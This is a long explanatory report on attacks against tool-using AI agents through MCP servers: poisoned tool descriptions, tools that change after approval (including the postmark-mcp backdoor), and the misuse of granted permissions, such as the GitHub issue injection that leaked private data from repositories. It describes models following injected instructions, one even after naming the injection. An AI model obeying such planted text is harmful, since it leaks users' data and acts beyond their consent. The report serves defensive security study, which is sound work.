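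Carelessly written descriptions often look more dangerous than they are. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran a simple scanner over 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, and it flagged nine. Six of the nine named another tool, for example to recommend a better one for text files. Shadowing descriptions also name another tool, but in these six cases the other tool belonged to the same server and the advice served the user's task.

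A carelessly written tool description can do harm even if nobody intended an attack. For example, if a developer writes "include the full conversation for context" in a parameter's explanation, the agent may send private text to the server. Reviewers should judge the text by its effect rather than the developer's motive, because users lose the same data either way.

The instruction "always call this first" is the hardest to judge. A database server's tool descriptions may reasonably tell the model to call `list_tables` before `run_query`. But one of the attacks in the comparison of clients described below used a logging tool whose description told the model to call it before any tool on any server. The logging tool received the name of each tool and the user's words. The two instructions differ in which tools they cover and what information they move.

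Even that is not enough for every case. A company might install such a logger, with an administrator's approval, to audit its own staff's agents. The text would be company policy, although the same text from a stranger would be an attack. No scanner can distinguish the two cases by wording alone, because the difference is whether the person who set the rule had the authority to do so.

### How often the attack works

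Wang and colleagues built the first large benchmark, MCPTox, from 45 real servers with 353 tools. For each test they put a poisoned description into a model's instructions beside the server's genuine tools, made a harmless request and recorded which call the model produced. An attack counted as successful if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action. The researchers did not run the calls, and the attack did not require the poisoned tool to run.

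The benchmark has 1,348 cases, although the published counts for its three types of attack add up to 1,497. Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and the highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7% on average, changed an argument of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, so their rates understate how often the poisoned description influenced the model.

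They also found that more capable models were often easier to attack. Turning on reasoning raised the average attack success rate across four sizes of Qwen3 from 15% to about 45%. This pattern has not held generally for 2026 models.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested finished products instead of bare models. In November 2025 they connected seven clients to a malicious server and tried four attacks. These used a calculator to request sensitive files, a logger to try to record all tool use, an account checker to produce a link with a hidden destination, and a configuration tool to instruct the model to download and run a script. In the table, "safe" means that the client or its model prevented the attack, "partial" that the attack went ahead with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" that it ran to completion undetected.

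| Client | File reading | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script | Checks descriptions | Shows arguments | Warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe | No | Partly | Yes |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | No | Partly | Partly |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Partly | Fully | Yes |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe | No | Partly | Partly |
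| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | No | Barely | No |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial | No | Barely | Partly |

No client systematically checked descriptions when a server registered its tools. Many of the "safe" results had other causes. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue resisted the file-reading attack because the model they used, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a terminal, where the attack could not produce a clickable link.

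The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effects of clients from those of models. Cursor ran on its default selection of models, so both the models and the editor may have contributed to its four failures. Huang and colleagues name Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure, although Cline and Cursor both ran the remote script when explicitly told to. Both rejected an obviously suspicious web address, but an attacker can easily avoid using one. The study also rates sandboxing, but based on documentation rather than tests.

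Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, ran the largest of these tests in July 2026. They tested 18 models in 12 set-ups, which were 11 frameworks (libraries for building agents) and a direct connection to OpenAI's interface. Each combination faced 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs. The tools actually ran, and a monitored web server stood in for the attacker's. Excluding runs that failed or that a framework did not support, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded.

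Of the 2,113 runs counted as successful, the planted secret reached the monitored server in 255, and the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret in another 487. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a call that matched the attack but did not contact the server, mostly because the call went to a dummy tool that recorded the request and sent nothing.

| Model | Successful attacks |
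|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, and may have tested different versions of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed the same tasks without poisoning, so a model that handles tools poorly could look resistant. The evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 is resistant is firmer, because it explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description.

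The low rates apply to known attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli drew their scenarios from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and did not adapt them to each model. Success rates still varied widely with how the instructions were written. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step worked in 66% of runs, while text hidden in invisible characters never worked.

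Better models also help less against attacks that exploit tool registration than against attacks that rely on wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines a related system through which web pages offer tools to agents. Moving from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to three newer models cut the average success rate of one wording attack from 74% to 59%, and of another from 35% to 17%. Two attacks that exploited registration still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time.

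### Where the flaw lies

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five. One report was about descriptions that change after approval and another about a missing check on arguments, rather than poisoned text as such. Even so, the replies show how far the parties disagree about whose fault the attack is.

Microsoft attributed the problem to the server and rejected the report on its AutoGen framework, because the attacker must already control an MCP server, which AutoGen's documentation treats as trusted. The company deepset took the same position on its Haystack framework. It expects users to vet a server as they would any outside service, though it promised to clarify its documentation. On this view, a poisoned description is like a malicious package, and the remedy is to remove it.

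That is right about who is to blame, but trust in a server has limits. Someone who connects a calendar service has agreed to let it handle appointments. Hostile text from that service might make an ordinary program display a wrong date, but it might make an agent redirect the user's mail. The user never agreed to that, and in many clients could not have seen the text that caused it.

The argument for blaming the client is that the host receives every description and handles every call, so ordinary code there can block an action before it happens. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) criticises clients for assuming that metadata is harmless and leaving all judgement to the model. It proposes running checks at registration and comparing each call with the user's intent.

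The developers of LangChain, a widely used framework, told Shaikh and Montaruli that the library is supposed to pass on information exactly as the server supplied it. That is a reasonable defence for a library, but a weaker one for an application that people use directly. A more serious problem is that filters miss many attacks, and Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner caught 20 of the 45 scenarios. The ones it missed used policy-like phrasing, other languages or invisible characters, or put the instruction outside the description.

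The measurements seem to favour blaming the model. The same attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against one model and 49.7% against another, while nine of the twelve set-ups had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The developer Simon Willison attributes the problem to models trusting any text that is convincing enough. If a model could reliably recognise poisoned text, the attack would stop working without any change to servers or clients.

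But the framework mattered more than the pooled figures suggest. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate differed by 36.5 percentage points across those nine set-ups. The library Pydantic AI also lowered its overall rate to 16.6% by refusing duplicate tool names, which stopped 250 runs before the model read anything. It is also unclear what a correct model would do, because a model has to follow descriptions to use tools, and its context contains no reliable sign of who had the authority to write each one. Recognizing an injection is not enough to stop it. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the injection in words and then made the call anyway.

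The remaining candidate is the protocol, which gives every server a free-text field with no limit on length or content and doesn't require anyone to check it. Kosman calls this an optimistic trust model, because it treats a well-formed schema as a safe one. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), concludes that implementers have to enforce safe defaults themselves.

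A stricter specification would help only in part. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest a field that marks text as prose or instruction, but the attacker would fill in that field, and most useful descriptions mix both. The protocol could also require hosts to show users the full description and record what they approved. That would make poisoned text easier to spot, but it would not stop a model from following it. When the maintainers of the protocol's software kit rejected the report on changed descriptions, they said that the protection is the host's review of tool calls.

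That answer relies on hosts letting users carry out such a review, which Cursor's dialog did not do in Invariant Labs' experiment. The underlying cause is that models follow instructions in tool descriptions, and nobody yet has a complete fix for that. A dialog that hides the argument containing a stolen key is a separate, ordinary defect in particular versions of a particular client, and the client's developer can fix it.

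## Tools that change after they were approved

A reviewer who reads a tool description carefully can still miss an attack if the text changes afterwards. Hosts commonly attach a user's approval to the tool's name, so if a mail server's operator rewrites `send_message`, the approval still applies to the new version, which the user has never examined.

Semantic drift is a change in what a tool means or does after someone has approved it, while its name stays the same. Drift that an attacker causes deliberately is called a rug pull. Invariant Labs used that term in April 2025 for a server that rewrites its description after approval. *MCP-38* uses the term more broadly, for any change in behaviour after an initial audit.

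### Four kinds of drift

A definition change alters the tool's description or parameter schema, which the model reads. In version 0.1.34 of the Desktop Commander server, the command tool took a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` parameter, which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that every old call stays valid after this update. But any rule a user has written about which commands are safe in one shell stops being reliable once the agent can pick another.

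A behaviour change alters a tool's code without changing its text. *Experience Rot* (2026), a study of agents that learned an earlier version of a tool, includes services in which a number takes on a new meaning between versions. The tool's definition is identical in both versions, and only the separate documentation explains the number. A request written for the old meaning gets the same success message as a correct one, so the agent has no sign that anything went wrong.

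In a redirection, the name stays the same but leads somewhere else. The operator may move a remote server to another host, or a new owner may take over a package or a domain. Redirection can also happen inside the user's own application when two servers offer a tool with the same name. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that Cursor always called whichever tool came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other. The list followed the order of the servers in a configuration file, so reordering that file could move the user's mail from one operator to another.

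A model's reading of a tool description can change even when the tool stays the same. If the host's developer switches to a new model, or the user installs another tool, the same description can lead to different calls. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), three small models worked on the same graph problems with the same tool description. Qwen3-8B called the tool in 81% of episodes, Llama-3.1-8B in 79% and Phi-4 in 45%. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses the word "distraction" for the way added tools can change which tool an agent selects for the same request. In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne describe cases where adding a reasonable tool makes the agent worse at the whole task. These effects don't require an attacker, but an attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of drift through shadowing.

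### Time of check, time of use

Semantic drift resembles a long-known software flaw called "time of check to time of use". In a typical case, a program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to one the user may not touch. With semantic drift, the approval is the check and every later call is a use. Programmers fix the file flaw by making the second step act on exactly the object that the first step examined, and pinning applies the same idea to tools. The main difference is that an attacker has to swap the file between the two steps, often within a fraction of a second, whereas an approval can stand for months and the operator can choose when to change the tool.

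A shorter gap of this type can occur between two of an agent's calls. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies such cases, for example when an agent checks a file and someone edits it before the agent acts. One of its remedies combines the two calls into a single tool, which leaves no gap for an edit. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the measures in *Mind the Gap* together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. Pinning the tool would not help here, because the change is in the data.

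A tool can also change after the model writes a call but before the server runs it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, built a tool whose description gave a safe default recipient. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left the recipient out, as the description allowed. While each call waited for permission, the researchers changed the default on the server, and all 12 calls delayed this way went to the new recipient. A user who inspected the arguments would have found nothing wrong, because they never changed.

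Real software can produce the same result. If a call does not specify private or public, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's tool server creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. Kim and Kang ran both versions side by side, as a company might during an upgrade. Whenever a model had read the new version's description and its call reached the old version, the request was for a public repository. Someone who controls the routing could cause this without changing either version's code.

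### Hijacked packages

Rug pulls also resemble attacks on software packages, in which someone takes over a maintainer's account or builds up a following, then slips malicious code into a new release. A rug pull on a local tool server is often such an attack. Package users now have some defences, such as published versions that nobody can alter and lock files that record which versions a project uses.

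These defences do little when the server is remote, because the user has no copy to compare. They also do little against an attacker who changes only the description that the server sends.

### The postmark-mcp backdoor

The best-documented hostile update so far is an ordinary package attack on a tool server. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had a tool server available on GitHub. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, a developer copied that code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark's *Security Alert* confirms that the package was not Postmark's and that the company had not published its own server on npm.

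The first fifteen versions of the postmark-mcp package worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025, contained one extra line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address at a domain Koi linked to the package's developer. Koi's monitoring software flagged the new behaviour. When the company asked the developer for an explanation, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying mail.

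Koi reports that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so this was a behaviour change. An approval prompt could have shown the correct recipient, subject and body for each email while the server added the extra address. The attack is also model-independent under the replacement test, since a fixed program calling the same tool would have leaked the same mail.

The extent of the damage is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that roughly 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were affected, which it presents as a guess. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm, though automated builds may have inflated that count.

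Because the package was local and had version numbers, the warnings could specify which versions were affected. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) lists 1.0.16 and all later versions, and classifies the problem as CWE-506 (embedded malicious code), without a CVE identifier. Koi and Postmark told users to remove the package, search their mail logs and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

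### A census of the public registry

A single attack doesn't show how often tools change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for changes across the official MCP registry, a public directory where anyone can publish a server under a name. Its snapshot, from August 2026, covers 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records going back to September 2025.

Only the 8,900 servers with more than one version could show a change. Kraishan compared each of their versions with the next, 37,160 comparisons in all, on the three fields for which the registry keeps a history: the server's description, its packages and the addresses of its remote endpoints. Kraishan classed a change as additive if it added something and kept the old, as breaking if it withdrew a package or an address, and as silent if the identifiers stayed the same but the description or the destination changed.

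| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change in the three fields | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| At least one additive change | 21.0% |
| At least one breaking change | 15.7% |
| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
| Remote endpoint moved to another host | 4.2% |

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it looks. The census counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten theirs. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) explains that the registry's description is a blurb of at most 100 characters about the whole server. The model does not read this blurb when it chooses a tool. The registry's records contain no tool definitions, so the census cannot detect a new parameter in `send_message` or a hostile sentence in its description. Many of the silent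 changes it does count may be improvements to marketing text.

The 4,547 servers that changed make up about 21% of the whole registry. Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days in the spring and summer of 2026, with consistent results. Of the servers he observed often enough to judge, 75.2% had no change in any field, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of the changes. The description changed within 30 days on only 3.3% of servers.

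The most worrying finding in the census is that 370 servers moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan believes that most of these were routine migrations, but the registry has no field that distinguishes a migration from a takeover. Such a move endangers only clients that look the name up again, because a client that stored the old address will keep using it. Bharti's data also include 764 names that disappeared from the registry and later returned. They returned 778 times in total, 43 of them with a changed record. Each name belongs to a verified GitHub account or domain, which makes it hard for a stranger to claim an abandoned one, but Bharti had no ownership data and could not rule this out.

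Kraishan also found that among servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of publication, and Bharti found that changes were most frequent in a server's first week. Kraishan's conclusion that an install-time review is typically out of date the same day is too strong, because new publishers often correct their entries immediately, and a user who installs the server a month later reviews the corrected version.

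The census also found a link between drift and ordinary security problems. Among 6,699 servers with several versions and available source code, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding, where odds are the number of servers with such a finding divided by the number without one. Kraishan concludes that silent drift triples the odds, which sounds causal, but more cautiously suggests in the results section that sloppy development leads to both. Project size could also explain some of the link. In a separate model, the odds of a finding nearly doubled with each unit on a logarithmic scale of the number of files, and larger projects may well publish more versions in which something can change. The comparison of drifting and stable servers did not adjust for size.

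A "finding" is also not necessarily a vulnerability. Kraishan's scanner searched code for 31 text patterns, such as one for servers that accept connections from any network, without running any servers. One person checked 294 findings by hand and confirmed 56% of them. The confirmed share was 17% for command injection and 71% for servers open to the network without a login, the class that dominates the high-severity results.

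The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers whose code it examined, but it could only recognise blatant wording and recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. It also examined only one copy of each server's code, so it could not have detected that a line had been added, as happened in postmark-mcp.

Many registry entries do not lead to a working server. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tried to start 400 randomly chosen local servers from npm, and only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client. The census covers what publishers list, so the tools people use could be more or less stable.

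### What pinning catches

Pinning means recording the approved version of a server, or a hash of the approved tool description, and refusing anything different. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and even a one-letter edit changes it. For example, if a user approves `send_message` with fields for recipient, subject and body, and its description later changes, the new hash won't match the recorded one and the changed tool will be refused.

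A harmless update to an email tool adds "separate several addresses with commas" to the description of the recipient field. A careless update adds an optional field, `copy_to`, because a customer wanted archive copies. The developer means well and all old calls still work, but the user may have allowed the host to email the accountant without asking, and a rule that checks only the recipient no longer controls where the mail goes. A stranger could now send an email that gets the model to fill in the new field. In a hostile update, the operator secretly copies every email, as in postmark-mcp, or plants an instruction in the tool's description.

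| Change | Kind of drift | Pinned version of a local package | Pinned hash of the whole tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording for the recipient | Definition change | Keeps the old text until the user updates | Raises an alarm nobody needed |
| New `copy_to` field | Definition change | Keeps the old schema until the user updates | Raises an alarm |
| Hostile instruction in the description | Definition change | Keeps the old text until the user updates | Raises an alarm |
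| Code that secretly copies each mail | Behaviour change | Keeps the old code until the user updates | Misses it |
| Name leads to a new operator | Redirection | Keeps the old copy of a package, but does nothing for a remote server | Misses it if the new operator sends the same text |
| New model or second mail server | Changed reading | Misses it | Misses it |

The version pin only postpones the change, although it looks stronger in the table. Someone has to examine the new code when the user updates. If a local package forwards each mail to the vendor's web service, that service can still change despite the pin. The pin also has to cover the package's dependencies, since a compromised dependency can change what the server does under the same version number.

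Signing releases does not stop a publisher from adding malicious code to a tool after it was approved. A host can record a publisher's signing key and check each release against it, but *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) notes that the signature covers a hidden routine as well as the legitimate code around it. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 himself. *ETDI* (2025) proposes signed, versioned tool definitions that can include a hash of the API contract, the formal description of the interface to the service behind the tool. The hash would reveal a change to that contract even if the tool's own text stayed the same, but it would not reveal that a server was following the contract while sending a copy of the data elsewhere.

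Ameur and colleagues measured how often pinning would interrupt users. They extracted the tool lists from 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and tested different rules for when an update needs new approval. Hashing the whole definition would have required 2,004 new approvals for tools that users already had, 807 of them only because a description or title had changed. Hashing only the parameter schema would have required 1,197, but it would miss a poisoned description.

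Their own rule requires new approval only when the new schema lets the model send something the old one did not, such as a value for `copy_to`. That brought the number down to 645 and still stopped all 412 updates that kept old calls working while allowing new values. At least 76 of these added or widened an argument that matters for security, such as one that sets a destination. A handful of servers produced most of them. To achieve the lower count, the rule ignores descriptions, so users would need another defence against tool poisoning. In a staged test with a scripted agent, changed code behind an unchanged schema got past every rule, including the pins.

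Pinning a tool server to an older version keeps that version's bugs along with its approved text. Kim and Kang found that version 0.22.2 of the database server DBHub altered data even in its read-only mode, while 0.22.6 rejected the changes. Strict pinning can also block harmless calls. In one comparison of six waiting calls, exact pinning blocked all six, although only three would have had a different effect on the new version.

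On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products, including software kits, host applications and a scanner, to see what happens when an approved tool starts to accept more inputs. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asks the user to approve the tool again. VS Code identifies a tool by its name, so its approval still applies after the change. Vercel's AI kit can report changed definitions if the developer turns that feature on. The scanner mcp-scan used to pin descriptions but dropped the feature in version 0.4.6. The behaviour of Claude Desktop and Cursor is unclear from their documentation.

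The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes pinning a little easier but does not require it. According to the changelog, tool lists no longer vary from one connection to the next, and the revision recommends that servers send tools in a fixed order. A client that hashes the entire list should therefore see fewer false alarms.

A security review should be pinned to the exact text the reviewer read, because its verdict applies only to that text. Bharti's scanner had 18,543 live verdicts on registry descriptions, and 747 of them referred to text that publishers had since replaced or that was already out of date when the scanner read it. He recommends repeating a check whenever the hash changes and regularly sweeping the full registry. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed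 next.

### When maintenance becomes a security flaw

Software is supposed to change, so a change to an approved tool is not in itself a vulnerability. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. If each of these changes were treated as a vulnerability, there would be too many advisories for anyone to read. Asking users about every edit would also worsen consent fatigue.

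Even well-meant changes to a server can make agents worse at their tasks. Liu and colleagues had a language model update 123 servers in ways modelled on real releases, and gave agents the same tasks before and after the updates. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The updates gave nobody access to anything, so this is a reliability problem, which developers can deal with through testing.

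Ameur and colleagues offer a better dividing line than whether a tool has changed. They single out arguments that decide what a tool acts on, where it sends data, whose identity it uses or how it runs. If we extend that idea beyond schemas, drift becomes a security flaw when any of these can go beyond what was approved and the approval still applies. The comma advice in the mail server changes none of them, but the `copy_to` field does. Its developer had no bad intentions, which makes the change an accident rather than a rug pull, but the user's mail is equally exposed either way.

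Browsers already disable an extension when an update asks for a new permission, as Ameur and colleagues note. A host that did the same for tools would ask the user to approve the `copy_to` update. A host that lets the old approval stand has a defect that its developer can fix. The host can't ask about the secret copies, because they are never visible to it. In that case the flaw is in the server, and the user's remedy is to remove the server.

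Redirections call for the same judgement about what the user agreed to. A company that moves its mail server to a new cloud provider is still the party the user approved, but a buyer who takes over the domain is not. Since the two cases look alike from outside, Kraishan proposes that registries treat every change of host as a breaking release that needs fresh consent.

The rule fits least well when a new model interprets an unchanged tool description differently. If the model starts sending the tool longer extracts of the user's mail, for example, the user is worse off, but no version of the tool is faulty and restoring an old one would change nothing. The host's developer chose the new model, so that developer is responsible for testing the approved tools again before users get the model.

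## Misuse of permissions that were properly granted

Capability abuse is the harmful use of permissions that a tool or agent legitimately holds. It can happen even when a tool's description is accurate and neither the description nor the code has changed since the user approved the tool, because a stranger may be able to steer how the agent uses it. If an email gets the mail assistant to forward the user's last ten messages, the assistant uses only `read_message` and `send_message`, both of which the user granted.

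In privilege escalation, an attacker gains rights that nobody granted. For example, the path traversal flaw in the attachment tool lets an attacker make the tool write files outside the one folder the user allowed. A developer can fix this by adding the missing check. When a stranger abuses the two mail tools, however, every check may pass.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of authorization among cooperating agents, describes the mail case well: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." But it counts any use of permissions beyond what the task requires as escalation, which would include most capability abuse. The distinction between the two is clearer if escalation means only gaining rights that nobody granted.

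### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned users' source code into programs, was in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

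The billing records were in SYSX too. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, so the output replaced the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking the one file name would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The output code was correct when it was written, and in Hardy's account it became wrong when the operators added the licence.

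The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the licence, and when it opened a file it could not indicate which authority it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred what he calls a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would then pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could pass one for the billing file only if they already had it. In "capability abuse", the word is used more loosely to mean anything a tool or agent can do.

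### The same problem in an agent

The mail assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. If the model follows an instruction in a stranger's email, its next tool call uses the user's authority to do something the stranger has no authority to do.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways AI agents differ from Hardy's case. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text it reads. The authority passes through several people, programs and services. The hostile request arrives in a document, email or tool result instead of as an explicit call.

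In its worked example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without telling it that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term "confused deputy" for cases where the user who gives the command lacks a permission that the agent has. For example, an employee asks a company agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them with its own administrative access. The mail attack falls outside that definition because the mailbox belongs to the user.

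In both situations a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, but the remedies differ. The company can make its agent act with the employee's own permissions. This does not stop the hostile email, because the stranger wants to use the user's own permissions.

### How two harmless tools leak a file

Suppose a user connects one server that reads files in a documents folder and another that fetches web pages.

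| Tools connected | Permission | Takes in strangers' text | Reads private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Read the documents folder | No | Yes | No |
| `fetch_page` | Request any public web address | Yes | No | Yes, inside the address |
| Both | Both of the above | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the least obvious. `fetch_page` only reads, but each request reveals the requested address to whoever runs the site, and an address can contain text. A hostile page could tell the agent to read a contract from the folder, put its text in an address on the attacker's site, and request that address. The attack needs both tools, because `read_file` cannot send the text anywhere and `fetch_page` cannot read the folder.

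Both tools can accurately carry the read-only hint, so a host that automatically approves read-only tools would run the whole sequence without asking. *MCP-38* notes that each operation in such a leak looks legitimate, and only the pattern of data movement reveals it. Real tools also don't fit the table neatly. `read_file` can return a stranger's text if the user saved the file from an email, and `fetch_page` alone could leak the conversation itself.

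In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measures how common tools with these abilities are. The researchers collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers, used a language model to pick out 5,666 that might have at least one of the three abilities, and ran those in a real client. They confirmed at least one ability in 1,062 tools (8.7% of all those collected) on 370 servers (27.2%). Of these tools, 487 took in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 sent data out; some did more than one.

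Only two servers offered all three abilities, so most leaks of this type would need tools from several servers. Zhao and colleagues call the confirmed tools exploitable, but a file reader, for example, is meant to read files. Their figures count tools that could form part of an attack. The count is probably low, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain.

Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains of three tools each and ran every chain ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution switched on. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most reliable chain, which fetched a page, read a file and sent an email, worked eight times out of ten. The chain that never worked combined web scraping, work plans and the names of music collections, which the researchers think were too unrelated for a model to link.

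The attack's success depended heavily on the model. The researchers tested the page, file and mail chain in five clients with three wordings of the hostile text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75. They did not adapt the wordings to the two resistant models, so a more persistent attacker might still get those models to leak data.

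Secrets can cross between tools even without an attacker. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MCPHunt*, planted fake credentials in files, databases and other sources, gave agents ordinary tasks, and used a detector to search the agents' tool calls for the planted text. Some tasks, such as producing a summary, report or script, could be completed without the credentials. The detector flagged 11.5% to 41.3% of runs on these tasks, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from zero to 74.4% depending on where the data came from and where it went.

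Explicit instructions lowered the rate to 0.3% in the best case but worked less well on other models. These runs involve no abuse, since nobody wanted the credentials moved, but they can still leave a password in a report that people with fewer permissions may later read.

### A public issue on GitHub

Willison was commenting on an attack that Invariant Labs published on 26 May 2025. GitHub stores code in public and private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. GitHub's official tool server lets an agent work with every repository that the user's access token covers.

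Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a test account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. The researchers filed an issue on the game asking for more information about its author, then had Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

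Every component stayed within its permissions. GitHub's rules let a stranger file the issue. The server had the user's token, which covered the private repositories as well as the public one. The agent had permission to use the server's tools. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each call, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, as Invariant Labs points out.

The agent went wrong when it opened the private repositories after reading the issue. The user had asked about one public repository, but nothing limited the agent to it. The model's mistake triggered the leak, and the token's broad access made it possible.

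Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching the server. The company recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need and limiting each session to one repository, a rule its own product can enforce. The rule would have stopped this attack, but it also blocks legitimate work that spans repositories.

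In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the remote version of its server would scan tool inputs in public repositories for exposed secrets and block them by default. This catches credentials but would probably miss private details such as a salary or a plan to move. In December, GitHub (2025) added a lockdown mode. According to GitHub's documentation, in public repositories this mode shows the agent only issues and comments from people with push access, who can change the code directly.

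Lockdown mode blocks the route that Invariant Labs used, so a change to the server can help more than the company suggested. It also stops the agent from seeing bug reports from the public, which are a main reason to have it read public issues.

The new check also had a flaw, listed in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*. When one server handled several users over HTTP, it ran every user's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server could therefore pass an outsider's text to the model as if it were safe. This is an ordinary access-control bug that a new release can fix.

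A stranger's text can also make an agent change something without leaking any data. *mcp-security-workshop* (sammorrowdrums, 2026), a catalogue of published exploits, includes a June 2025 attack on the tool server for Heroku, a service that runs web applications. The attacker put instructions into an application's output, and an agent that read the output transferred ownership of the application to the attacker. The attack needed only hostile text and one powerful tool, and no private data had to leave, so checking only for Willison's three conditions would miss it.

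### Anthropic's Git server

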